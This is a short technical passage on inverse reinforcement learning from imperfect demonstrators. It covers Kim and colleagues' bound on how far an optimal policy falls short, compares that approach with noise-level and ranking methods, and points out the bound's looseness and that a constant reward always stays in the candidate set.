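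Imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards consistent with a declared limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. They show that, under every remaining reward, a truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible return per step by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the total difference between that policy's visits and any weighted average of the demonstrators' visits, and the second is the average of the declared limits. The demonstrators can therefore make up for each other's mistakes, as long as some mixture of them resembles optimal behaviour.

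They compare this with two common alternatives, one that gives each demonstrator a separate noise level and one that learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each, they construct datasets that make the bound as small as desired but leave the learned reward wrong by a fixed amount.

The bound can be less informative than it sounds, because the rewards sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. With 100 pairs, the average reward is 0.01, so a bound of 0.15 would be very loose. A constant reward also stays in the set whatever the limits are, so an algorithm that only has to satisfy the limits may return it. The analyst therefore needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.
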